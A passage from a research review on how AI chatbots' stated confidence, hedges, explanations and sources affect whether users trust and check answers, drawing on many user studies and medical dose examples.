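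Steyvers and colleagues also varied the length of the explanations. Some were a single sentence, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]", while the long GPT-3.5 explanations had a median of 115 words. Participants were more confident in an answer when its explanation was longer, but they were no better at telling whether it was right, with an average AUROC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the single sentence. A chatbot that adds three paragraphs of explanation to a dose could therefore make readers more confident in the dose without helping them judge it.

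To estimate the effect of matched wording, the researchers kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, they counted "not sure" as a match for confidence of up to 65% and "sure" as a match for confidence above 75%. They chose these cut-offs using the same ratings, which could exaggerate the benefit. But when they averaged the GPT-3.5 results over every pair of cut-offs they tried, people's AUROC was 0.649 and their calibration error was 0.203, both still better than with ordinary explanations.

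Matching the wording to the model's confidence helped participants judge the model but didn't improve their own answers, because most of them didn't know the subject well enough to correct it. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Similarly, a warning that a dose is doubtful won't help readers who don't know the correct dose, unless it prompts them to check the medicine's leaflet.

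### Explanations, sources and contradictions

An explanation can persuade people to accept an answer even when the answer is wrong. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered eight difficult two-option questions with help from a fictional AI system called Theta. Theta was right on half of them. Its answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The last column of the table averages participants' accuracy over Theta's right and wrong answers.

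| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations increased agreement with right and wrong answers alike. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. (Participants agreed with wrong answers so often partly because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong.)

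Explanations and sources also made people less inclined to ask for more information. When Theta gave a wrong answer with no explanation or sources, 65.3% of participants wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask. When it gave a wrong answer with both, only 25.6% did, and participants were more confident in their own answers. The drop suggests that a fuller answer leaves people more satisfied, even when it is wrong.

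Links are of limited help if people don't open them. Participants opened at least one source in 26% of the cases where Theta provided any, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them and 19.5% when there were no sources. People chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful to begin with. Most people who opened a source in these cases still answered incorrectly, although the linked pages were relevant and generally accurate.

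Some participants said that the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible. Sohn et al. (2025) cite earlier research in which a citation increased trust even when the source was irrelevant. The sources in the Theta experiment were more relevant than that, so less relevant links might not have reduced agreement with wrong answers.

A few of Theta's explanations contradicted its answers. It answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which simple arithmetic shows is only about half. Participants still agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that had contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those whose explanations were consistent. Contradictions arose on only three of the 12 questions and the researchers hadn't assigned them at random, so some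 of the difference may come from the questions.

Before this experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer three questions each, then try the same questions again with follow-up prompts. Participants' confidence rose in 19 of 47 cases, but they changed their answers in only three. Some said they felt surer because ChatGPT had given the same answer several times, in effect treating that agreement as a confidence score.

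### Wording and strength of belief

An answer can make someone surer of what they already think, and this affects whether they should check. If a wrong dose is 20 times as bad as the trouble of checking, a person who is 90% sure of the dose should check the leaflet. If a chatbot's reply makes them 96% sure, they can skip the check. A study that recorded only which dose they chose would find no change.

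Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, measured such changes by asking 304 people to place their belief in a claim on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after reading an AI response. They calculated

belief shift = a × (belief after − belief before),

where a is 1 if the response supports the claim and −1 if it opposes it. A positive shift is therefore a move towards the AI system's position. Someone who goes from 70 to 85 after a supportive response has a shift of 15 without changing sides, while someone who goes from 40 to 65 has a shift of 25 and changes sides.

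Half of the claims were factual and half were opinions. The responses contained either one fact and one citation or several of each. They were also hedged ("I'm not sure"), emphatic ("undoubtedly") or neither, which the researchers called medium confidence. Beliefs shifted by an average of 10.6 points after hedged responses, 15.6 after medium ones and 13.2 after emphatic ones. Compared with hedging, medium confidence also made people more likely to change sides, but emphatic wording didn't reliably do so. More detailed responses shifted beliefs further and led more people to change sides.

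In the experiment, medium confidence meant a plain statement with no sign of doubt, which is how chatbots often answer. The result therefore suggests that a chatbot can be persuasive without sounding emphatic. It doesn't show that expressing moderate doubt is persuasive, and hedged responses had the least effect.

The AI system was always right on the factual claims, and the share of participants on the correct side rose from 63.3% to 80.0% after they read its responses. Wu and colleagues therefore can't tell whether detail and plain wording would have been equally persuasive in support of a false claim. The explanations in the Theta experiment increased agreement with wrong answers, which suggests that detail, at least, can mislead.

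Xu, Song and Lee had 156 people play Codenames, a word-guessing game, with simulated help from a language model that expressed low, medium or high uncertainty. Medium uncertainty led to the most trust, the most satisfaction and the best performance, regardless of how accurate the help was. However, a word game has lower stakes than a decision about a medical dose, and the study leaves open whether medium uncertainty would lead people to check an answer or simply to like the system more.

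Because expressing moderate uncertainty increased trust at every level of accuracy, a developer who wanted users to trust a chatbot could have it hedge every answer, including on questions it usually gets wrong. The hedges would then not help users choose which answers to check, just as a stated confidence of 60% on every answer would not.

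## Whether confidence displays change how often users check

A confidence display can change both how many answers people check and which ones. A display could be good without increasing the number of checks if it shifted them from answers that are probably right to answers that are probably wrong. Researchers studying control-room alarms looked at this years before ChatGPT.

### Alarms that show how likely they are to be right

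An ordinary alarm is either on or off. Designers usually make alarms very sensitive so that they miss few real faults, but this also causes false alarms. After many of these, operators may ignore alarms, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. If operators can look at the underlying data, they may instead check every alarm and neglect their other work. A likelihood alarm has an extra level, so that red means a fault is likely and amber means one is possible.

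In *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, Wiczorek and Manzey compared the two kinds of alarm with 60 people in a simulated chemical plant. Participants did two jobs at once. In one, they calculated how much of a chemical to order and earned 1.5 points for each correct order. In the other, an alarm system tested a new container of the finished product every eight seconds, and participants lost 2 points if they repaired a good container or passed a faulty one. Half of the participants could click a button to see the raw data, a picture with 15 green marks for a good container and 16 for a faulty one.

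Both systems raised 68 alerts for every 100 containers. The ordinary system showed them all in red. The likelihood system showed 52 in amber and 16 in red, and 14 of the red alerts were correct. The table shows what participants did when they could see the raw data.

| Alert | Checked the data | Repaired without checking |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alarm | 92% | 1% |
| Likelihood alarm, amber | 92% | 1% |
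| Likelihood alarm, red | 37% | 63% |

Participants made about 63 checks per 100 containers with ordinary alarms and 54 with likelihood alarms. The two groups judged the containers equally well, but the people with likelihood alarms completed more orders. They saved time by checking less when the alarm indicated higher confidence.

Skipping the check on a red alarm made sense under this scoring. These alarms were wrong 2 times in 16, so repairing without checking lost 0.125 × 2 = 0.25 points on average. If an order took 10 seconds, a participant could earn 0.25 points in 1.7 seconds, probably less time than it takes to count 16 green marks.

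People trusted likelihood alarms more than ordinary ones. They also trusted both kinds more when they could check the data, which fits Pyae's view that trust and checking aren't opposites.

These participants had advantages that chatbot users usually lack. They had practised on 60 containers and heard a sound after each wrong decision, so they had some idea how often each colour was right. Checking was also quick and always gave a definite answer.

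In *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey found that likelihood alarms had no advantage over ordinary alarms once checking became harder. This is a little surprising, because each avoided check should then save more effort. Perhaps people also check ordinary alarms less when checking is harder, which would leave fewer checks to avoid.

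People also respond to how often a system has been wrong. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) found that when people could check an unreliable system's alarms, they mostly did so instead of ignoring them. *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications* (Wiczorek and Meyer) compared systems prone to false alarms with systems prone to missing faults. When the risk seemed high, people using the systems prone to false alarms re-checked more often, even when there was no alarm. If chatbot users behave similarly, needless hedges might lead them to check unhedged answers more often too.

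### Hedged answers to medical questions

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment on hedging by a language model. The researchers asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional search engine called AI System A. These answers came, with small edits, from Microsoft's Copilot, and the researchers chose the questions so that half of the answers were wrong.

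One group saw the answers without hedges. In two other groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or in an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge gave no information about whether an answer was wrong. A fourth group saw no AI answers.

| Measure | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
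|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Final answer was right | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Minutes per question | 2.13 | 2.10 | 2.03 | 1.57 |
| Opened a link (recorded) | 2.7% | 7.2% | 3.9% | – |
| Read the linked sources (self-reported) | 74.7% | 85.5% | 81.7% | – |
| Searched the internet (self-reported) | 19.1% | 27.0% | 23.2% | 92.9% |

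First-person hedges reduced agreement and improved accuracy. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same directions, but neither effect was statistically reliable. Although every measure of checking was somewhat higher in the groups that saw hedges, none of those differences was reliable either.

The estimated rates for opening links are very low because they describe a typical participant, and participants varied enormously. If 70 people in 100 never open a link and the other 30 always do, the overall rate is 30%, but a typical person's rate is zero. The actual overall rates in the three groups were between 30.6% and 34.9%. But participants reported reading the linked sources about twice as often as they opened one. Some may have counted reading the list of links as reading the sources. One participant assumed an answer was right if the title of a link agreed with it.

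Kim and colleagues also compared hedged and unhedged answers within each group. In the group shown first-person hedges, participants said they had done their own search for 34.1% of the hedged answers and 23.0% of the unhedged ones. They opened links for an estimated 9.9% of the hedged answers and 14.3% of the unhedged ones, but this difference wasn't reliable. The evidence that hedges prompted more checking is therefore self-reported. The researchers didn't record searches outside the experiment, so participants may really have searched more, or they may have said they did because they thought a careful person would have.

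Impersonal hedges increased the time people spent from 1.84 minutes on unhedged answers to 2.23 minutes on hedged ones, and reduced agreement from 84.7% to 70.9%. People could have spent the extra time checking the answer or just thinking about it.

On yes-or-no questions, people can answer correctly just by rejecting a wrong answer, so accuracy could improve without a clear increase in checking. When the AI was wrong, participants answered correctly 52.0% of the time if it hedged in the first person and 43.6% if it didn't. When the AI was right, the first-person hedge reduced their accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2%. Impersonal hedges had larger effects, raising accuracy from 32.8% to 48.0% when the AI was wrong and lowering it from 94.8% to 83.1% when it was right. Some participants may have checked the answers, but trusting hedged answers less, without checking them, could have produced the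 same results.

Having an AI answer at all affected how often people searched much more than hedging did. People without AI searched for 92.9% of questions, since they had no answer or links to start from, compared with 19.1% for people given unhedged AI answers. People without AI were also faster and more accurate, mainly because the AI was wrong half the time. First-person hedges raised accuracy most of the way to the no-AI level, but people who saw them still searched far less than people without AI.

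In a pilot by Sohn, Hong and Park, reported in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, participants opened the source for 70% of answers that began with "I'm not sure" and 30% of the others. The pilot had only six participants, so it is a reason to run a larger study but gives little evidence about how big the effect is.

### Scores on answers, steps and words

Villavicencio and colleagues recorded both link clicks and searches, which makes their experiment a better test of checking. They gave 192 Americans eight hard medical questions with two possible answers each. Almost all the participants had a degree, and none worked in medicine. Everyone saw answers that GPT-4o mini had written in advance, with links and a search panel beside them. Half the answers were wrong. Three of the four groups of 48 also saw a display of the model's uncertainty.

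The study used the displays described earlier: a bar with one score for the whole answer, a diagram scoring each step of the argument, and red highlighting on single words. Participants could point at a word to see its exact figure, or hide the highlighting on words below a chosen level of uncertainty.

| Measure | No display | One score per answer | Scores on steps | Word highlighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
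| Opened a link | 55.7% | no reliable change | 31.8% | no reliable change |
| Ran a search | 34.2% | no reliable change | 24.7% | no reliable change |
| Said they used the AI's answer | 67.5% | 64.7% | 74.3% | 63.5% |
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Final answer was right | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| Confidence in own answer (1–5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |

None of the displays increased checking. Step-level scores reduced it, with participants opening links on 31.8% of questions instead of 55.7%. Word highlighting made people more likely to agree with the AI, and the other two displays made them less sure of their own answers. No display reliably changed accuracy.

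These means come from the researchers' confirmatory analysis, which tested their main hypotheses, but some other figures in the paper disagree with them. For example, the step-level group's click rate is given in the text as 11.8% when the AI was right and 20.4% when it was wrong. Half the answers were right, which would make the overall rate about 16%, not 31.8%. A table of results for right and wrong answers also has a link-click percentage whose margin of error extends above 100%, perhaps because it counts clicks instead of questions with a click.

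The search results have a smaller inconsistency. The researchers report an odds ratio of 0.81 between the step-level group and the group with no display, but rates of 24.7% and 34.2% give about 0.63. In an exploratory analysis, people's confidence in the AI was highest in the step-level group and lowest in the group with no display, but in the confirmatory means the step-level group is lowest, at 3.44, and the group with no display has 3.58. The step-level group checked less on both logged measures and reported relying more on the AI, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its exact size.

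### Why step-level scores might reduce checking

Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that participants used the step-level scores as "internal verification", judging the answer by how certain the model was about each argument, and so felt less need for outside evidence. Participants didn't agree with the AI more often, which they should have done if they had simply trusted it more. They were also less sure of their own answers than people who saw no display, so the diagram hadn't just reassured them.

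However, this group saw both the scores and a diagram of arguments for and against the answer, and the diagram might have discouraged checking even without the scores. One member didn't verify because the tool seemed "to summarize all key information", which is a comment about its content rather than its confidence. In the Theta experiment, people had fewer follow-up questions when answers came with explanations and sources, although those answers had no confidence scores.

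The researchers also produced the scores for the three displays in different ways. They prompted the model for the whole-answer and step-level scores but calculated the word scores from token probabilities, and they adjusted only the step-level scores for calibration. They argue that each level of detail needs its own method and visual format, so using one format for all three would have made some displays unrealistic. That is reasonable if the aim is to compare displays a company might actually use. But because the displays differ in several ways, we can't conclude that scoring steps in itself makes people check less. A group that saw the same diagram without scores would have helped separate the effect of the scores from that of the diagram.

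The reduction in checking may not have done any harm. People with step-level scores searched on 33.9% of the questions the AI got wrong, almost the same as the overall rate for people with no display, but on only 15.7% of those it got right. The group with no display showed no reliable difference in how often they searched when the AI was right or wrong. Most of the searches that people with step-level scores skipped may therefore have been unnecessary. That would be a good result for a confidence display, because people would have shifted their checks towards the AI's errors.

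The evidence for this is weak, though, because the researchers found no reliable difference between groups in how much their searching depended on whether the AI was right. Better-aimed searches also didn't produce better answers, as the next table shows.

| Display | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% |
| One score per answer | 76.6% | 55.1% |
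| Scores on steps | 82.0% | 51.9% |
| Word highlighting | 88.6% | 57.3% |

People shown step-level scores checked less than people with no display, but they accepted right and wrong answers at almost the same rates. They didn't finish reliably faster, perhaps because the diagram took time to read.

Word highlighting increased agreement by about six points whether the AI was right or wrong, so the gains and losses cancelled out. Villavicencio and colleagues think the highlighting reassured people about individual parts of the answer. This could happen if readers take an unshaded word to mean the model is sure of the fact, though a high token probability doesn't mean the fact is right.

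Some participants used the highlighting to find the parts that needed checking, while others found it distracting. One person said that a lot of red words made them want to double-check, and someone in the single-score group said they had to "really dig" when the figure was around 50%. These comments suggest that some people checked more when uncertainty was high. If they also checked less when it was low, the group's average could stay the same. The main analyses compare the displays with each other and right answers with wrong ones, so they don't show whether people checked low-confidence answers more than high-confidence ones. The alarm experiment did make that comparison, and most of the effect would not have shown up in its averages.

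Many participants were already suspicious of AI answers. Even without a confidence display, people often checked because chatbots had given them wrong information before and because the links and search panel were in plain view. A display might have more effect on people who don't normally think of checking.

### Highlighting the numbers that matter

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, found that one display did make people look again. Participants chose between pairs of SUVs for a delivery business. The better vehicle had more cargo space relative to its length, so participants needed both measurements for each SUV.

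In a first experiment, 90 people used either an ordinary search engine or a search tool built on GPT-3.5. The last task included a Toyota 4Runner because the model tended to give its cargo space with the rear seats up, when the question required them down. On this task, 93% of people with the search engine chose correctly, compared with 47% of those with the AI tool. Nobody who got the wrong measurement asked about it again. The two groups rated their tools as about equally reliable, so most people who were misled probably didn't know it.

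The second experiment tested confidence highlighting on 120 people. They all used a tool built on the older GPT-3, which gave the researchers access to token probabilities. One group saw no highlighting. A second saw measurements in red if the model had given them a probability of 50% or less, and a third also saw the other measurements in green. Participants did two easy tasks and then one in which the tool's first answer often contained errors.

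| Measure | No highlighting | Red only | Red and green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries per easy task | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Queries on the task with errors | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Right choice on the task with errors | 26% | 53% | 58% |

Highlighting roughly doubled accuracy on the task with errors. It also made people ask more questions on that task, without a reliable increase on the easy tasks. Spatharioti and colleagues also examined people who began by asking the tool for the whole comparison at once. Without highlighting, 19 people did this on the last two tasks, and only two of them made a useful follow-up query on either. With highlighting, 24 people did this on the second task and made 5 useful follow-ups, while 31 did it on the third task, where the errors appeared, and made 15.

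These people checked more when they had good reason to. They were also more likely than people without highlighting to complain that the tool gave no sources. But their ratings of its reliability were not clearly lower, so a study that measured only trust would have missed the change in behaviour.

The red highlighting may have worked better than the hedges or the medical displays mainly because it appeared where the errors were. The researchers arranged this by giving the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one on the third task. The model was usually right and confident when it had the measurements, and often wrong and unsure when it didn't. By contrast, Kim and colleagues hedged answers at random, and Villavicencio and colleagues used their model's own confidence scores without selecting questions where the scores worked well. Those scores may have been too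 high on wrong answers to help much.

The highlighting also marked the exact numbers that determined the answer, so a participant who saw a cargo volume in red knew what to ask about next. A single score for a whole medical answer doesn't show which part to check, and shading every doubtful word can draw attention to words that don't affect the conclusion.

Checking was also far easier in the car tasks, where a participant could ask for the cargo space again in the same search box and get a number. The medical questions were hard to answer even with a search engine. One participant in Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment reported verifying carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half of the questions right. Under the threshold rule, a check this unreliable is worth less.

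Participants in the car experiment had no links to open, so they checked the tool by asking it again. This worked unusually well because the researchers had given the tool the right measurements from the second query onwards, whereas an ordinary chatbot might repeat its mistake. The experiment is good evidence that clear warnings can make people re-check answers, but its accuracy figures probably overstate how much asking again would help in everyday use.

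There were only two vehicles to choose from, so someone who saw a red number could also have been right by switching without checking. The extra queries show that many people did check, but not how much of the improvement came from checking.

### Steps missing from an answer

Confidence displays can mark only what an answer contains, but an answer can also be wrong because it leaves something out. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, tested whether people notice such omissions. They asked participants to write plans for four events, such as a camping trip and an office recruitment event, and offered some of them advice that GPT-4 had written. They had secretly removed an important step from each piece of advice, and they used GPT-4 to judge whether each participant's own plan included that step.

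In the first study, 200 people chose whether to see the advice and asked for it for 81% of events. The missing step appeared in 15.2% of plans written with the advice and 30.5% of those written without it. People who turn down advice may know more about planning events, so the second study assigned 300 people at random to receive advice or not. This time the researchers removed three steps from each piece of advice. People with advice included 17.9% of the missing steps, and people without it included 24.7%. Seeing an incomplete plan therefore made people less likely to think of what was missing, though the effect was smaller than the first study suggested.

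Participants had also rated, from 1 to 7, how confident they were in the AI's information and in their own ability to plan the event. The advice itself came with no confidence score. In both studies, confidence in the AI did not predict whether people included the missing steps. Self-confidence predicted this only in the second study, where people one standard deviation higher in self-confidence included about 5 percentage points more of the missing steps.

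People who were less confident in the AI may have checked its advice more carefully, as we might expect, but still not noticed the gap. Colombatto and colleagues also warn that so few people in the first study included the missing step that a relationship with confidence would have been hard to detect.

The researchers call this measure response verification, but it doesn't record whether people checked the advice. Someone could add a missing step from memory without examining the advice, or search for other camping plans and still leave the step out. The result is better evidence about whether people catch omissions than about how often they look for them.

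The advice made the plans more complete overall. In the second study, people with advice included 55.5% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 43.5% for people without it. Those with advice copied much of a detailed plan, including its gaps. A longer plan can look finished, which may be why they didn't search for more steps.

Highlighting words by confidence doesn't help users notice omissions, because the missing information isn't there to highlight. For example, a reply about an antibiotic might give the correct dose but leave out the daily maximum. Every word could deserve its high confidence score, and the reader would still need to check the leaflet to find out that the maximum was missing.

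## What happens to checking when the stated confidence is wrong

Stated confidence can be too high, too low, or higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Suppose a user checks a medicine's leaflet whenever a chatbot states a confidence below 80%. If the chatbot gives a wrong dose at 95%, the user takes it without checking. If it gives the right dose at 60%, the user checks it unnecessarily, or discards it and perhaps settles on a worse one. If it hedges the right dose but states a wrong daily maximum without hedging, the user checks the dose and misses the error in the maximum.

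Most experiments on misstated confidence recorded whether people accepted an answer, not whether they checked it. Some gave participants no way to check, or told them not to.

### Overconfidence

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants guessed, saw an AI system's suggestion and its stated confidence as a percentage, and then gave a final answer. The suggestions were right 70% of the time for everyone, but the average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Participants practised on ten photographs and then did 30 more, without learning which answers were right.

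A second experiment, with another 126 people, changed only the practice stage. The researchers told participants whether the AI system was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and showed them the right answers as they practised. In the table, misuse is the score for following wrong advice and disuse is the score for rejecting right advice.

| Average confidence | Told and given feedback? | Took the advice | Misuse | Disuse | Gain in accuracy (points) |
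|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% (calibrated) | No | 57.0% | 28.2% | 73.0% | 11.9 |
| 80% (overconfident) | No | 69.6% | 41.3% | 73.2% | 7.2 |
| 60% (underconfident) | No | 40.5% | 29.6% | 83.3% | 6.5 |
| 70% (calibrated) | Yes | 58.8% | 29.1% | 72.7% | 12.5 |
| 80% (overconfident) | Yes | 46.1% | 31.6% | 80.4% | 8.0 |
| 60% (underconfident) | Yes | 44.9% | 32.1% | 80.3% | 7.0 |

In the first experiment, people who saw inflated confidence figures took the AI system's advice more often and followed more of its wrong suggestions. Overstating confidence by ten points removed about two-fifths of the benefit of having the system.

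In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) came closer to measuring whether people decide to check. They showed bilingual participants difficult geography questions with only the opening of a model's reply, such as "I think it's", and asked whether they would rely on the reply or look up the answer themselves. Participants chose to rely on about 65% of strongly worded replies, such as "I am 100% sure it is". In a separate test on exam questions, GPT-4o was wrong in 11% of its strongly worded English replies and 15% to 16% of those in French, German and Japanese.

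Multiplying the two rates gives a rough probability that someone who sees a strongly worded reply will rely on it and be wrong. For GPT-4o, this was 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. These percentages don't describe current chatbots, because the model dates from 2024 and the researchers prompted it to use such wording. Participants also only said what they would do, and they may look things up less often than they say.

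### Underconfidence

In the first photograph experiment, understated confidence reduced the benefit of the advice as much as overstated confidence did. People who saw an average confidence of 60% took the advice only 40.5% of the time, and their accuracy rose by 6.5 points instead of 11.9.

This result is compatible with the earlier example of 1,000 answers, in which underconfident labels did far less harm than overconfident ones, because people could respond to low confidence differently in the two cases. The user in that example checked answers labelled with low confidence, and checking took little effort and always gave the right answer. Li and colleagues' participants could only keep their own guess or switch to the AI system's. People working without help were right 65.1% of the time, so on average participants did worse when they rejected the advice. Underconfidence therefore does more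 harm when it leads people to reject an answer than when it leads them to check it.

### Hedges on the wrong answers

A chatbot can hedge roughly the right number of answers but hedge the wrong ones. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied this with a puzzle. A person, the Helper, sees a target pattern and tells an AI system, the Worker, which of 24 similar pieces to place. A description such as "the pink spiral" might fit two of them. The Helper can't see the board, so they have to judge from the Worker's message whether it chose the right piece.

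The participants were 210 adults in the United Kingdom, recruited through an online panel. They read recorded exchanges rather than playing the game themselves. Taking the Helper's point of view, they said whether they would proceed, undo the move, ask the Worker to explain or verify, or give a more specific instruction. Only about 36% of the placements were right, so a careful observer should have objected often.

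Observers who saw the Worker's original messages accepted 79% of right placements and 78% of wrong ones. When the researchers added a precise description of the piece, acceptance of wrong placements fell to 57%. Two further groups saw the descriptions with hedges on some of them. For one group, the researchers used the answer key to put hedges on about half of the wrong placements and none of the right ones. For the other, they used the model's own uncertainty. They had asked the model separately for a probability p for each piece, and calculated

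H = −Σ p ln p,

which is larger when the probability is spread over more pieces. They added a hedge when H was above 1.34, slightly less than the value for four equally likely pieces. This flagged 29 wrong placements and 13 right ones.

| Hedges chosen by | Placement | Accepted with description only | Accepted in the group with hedges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | Wrong, hedged | 59% | 34% |
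| Answer key | Wrong, not hedged | 51% | 37% |
| Answer key | Right, not hedged | 79% | 74% |
| Model's uncertainty | Wrong, hedged | 57% | 41% |
| Model's uncertainty | Wrong, not hedged | 56% | 62% |
| Model's uncertainty | Right, hedged | 87% | 49% |
| Model's uncertainty | Right, not hedged | 69% | 72% |

With well-placed hedges, observers accepted far fewer wrong placements and about as many right ones. They did about as well as another group who could see the board. But no real system could place hedges this way, because that would require knowing which of its answers were wrong.

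The model's own hedges did more harm than good. When the model hedged on a right placement, acceptance dropped from 87% to 49%, and observers' average rating of how likely the piece was to be right fell from 82 to 59 out of 100. Acceptance of errors without a hedge rose slightly, possibly because people took the missing hedge as reassurance. Acceptance of the errors the model did hedge on fell, but the drop wasn't statistically reliable. The researchers report the drop on right placements only descriptively because it comes from 13 placements.

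These hedges were scarcely better than random ones. Of the 42 placements they flagged, 69% were wrong, compared with about 64% of all placements in the study. Poelitz and colleagues found a likely reason when they added look-alike pieces to the board. Errors rose from 19% to 50%, but H hardly changed, because the model often assigned a look-alike about as much confidence as it had assigned the right piece.

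The percentages above measure how often observers accepted placements, not how often they checked them. Even with ideal hedges, requests to explain or verify rose only from 8.0% to 12.3% of responses, and requests to undo the move from 17.5% to 20.1%. Observers who stopped accepting placements more often gave a clearer instruction instead. Asking the Worker to verify its own move is also a weaker check than consulting outside evidence.

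### Whether people notice without feedback

In Li and colleagues' first experiment, few participants noticed the miscalibration. After the practice photographs, they judged whether the AI system was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Of those with the overconfident system, 26% chose correctly, as did 29% of those with the underconfident one, slightly fewer than random guessing would give. Most thought the system was well calibrated.

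In the second experiment, 74% and 76% of participants chose correctly, but the researchers had told them the answer in advance, so this mostly shows that they remembered what they had read. Ten photographs would rarely have been enough to work it out, because a system with an average confidence of 80% should get about eight right, and this one got seven.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested a much larger fault. In their third experiment, 420 students answered reasoning questions and then received advice from an AI assistant on five of them. The assistant's first four recommendations were either all right or all wrong. On the fifth question, it always recommended a wrong answer after the student had answered correctly and with great confidence. The table shows how many students switched to the wrong answer.

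| Advice | Feedback after each question? | Assistant had been right | Assistant had been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint | No | 19% | 16% |

Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row didn't make the assistant any less persuasive, as the difference between 38% and 48% isn't reliable. In an earlier experiment without feedback, students rated an assistant that was always wrong as making more mistakes than one that was always right (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale). But they still followed its advice about as often on the last question (89% of the time against 90%).

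The researchers varied the assistant's accuracy, not its stated confidence, but an assistant that argues plainly for every wrong answer is an extreme example of overconfidence. They also told students not to use outside sources and excluded those who admitted doing so. Students allowed to check might have found the errors.

People can sometimes judge an adviser without feedback, for example when the advice is absurd or contradicts something they know. Jones and colleagues report that Pescetelli and Yeung found that people without feedback put more trust in advisers who confidently agreed with them. Judging advisers this way works only if people are usually right themselves. Someone who wrongly believes that 500 mg is the usual dose would gain confidence in a chatbot that repeated the mistake.

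### How quickly people adjust with feedback

People learn fast when they find out after every answer whether it was right. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people each completed 50 rounds of a task in which they saw an AI system's answer about which colour of moving dots was more numerous, along with its stated confidence. They judged whether the answer was right and immediately saw the result. The two colours were equally numerous, so only the stated confidence could help them judge. The system was right half the time.

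| Stated confidence | Correct judgements, rounds 1–10 | Correct judgements, rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

The researchers modelled a participant's belief v that the system was right, given its stated confidence c, as

ln[v/(1 − v)] = b + w × ln[c/(1 − c)].

Here b is general trust in the system and w is sensitivity to its confidence. After each round, the model adjusts both in proportion to the gap between the belief and the result. In the overconfident group, b fell from 0.62 to −1.9 and w rose to about 2.8. With these values, participants at first read a confidence of 60% as about a 70% chance of being right. By the end, they read 60% as about 32% and 80% as about 88%, so they had learned which confidence levels to trust instead of trusting all of them less.

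Participants had much more trouble with reversed confidence. In that group, 44% were still at or below 60% accuracy in the last 20 rounds, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. Most of them ended up ignoring the stated confidence. They would have done better to trust the low-confidence answers, but that goes against what people expect confidence to mean.

In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) studied how a short run of misleading confidence scores affects people who have started to learn that the scores are informative. Participants saw 60 answers with confidence scores. They judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement and then saw the result. For one group, answers 11 to 15 were all wrong but had confidence scores of 70% to 100%. The scores on all other answers were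 informative.

People who had seen the five confident errors later bet an average of 5 cents and judged 78% of answers correctly, compared with 7 cents and 89% in a group that saw none. Their bets remained lower for the rest of the session. A single confident error didn't reliably lower bets. After confident errors on mathematics or trivia, bets fell by 0.94 cents on that topic and by 0.53 cents on the other.

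Dhuliawala and colleagues treat the bets as a measure of trust, but participants could bet heavily that an answer was wrong. A small bet therefore shows that participants doubted their own ability to judge the answer. In everyday use, that would be a good reason to check it, but the experiment couldn't show whether people would. When the researchers tried real trivia questions, some participants looked up the answers to win more money. The researchers classed this as misconduct and switched to invented questions that nobody could look up, though the original version might have been more interesting for studying checking.

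### Why unchecked errors teach nothing

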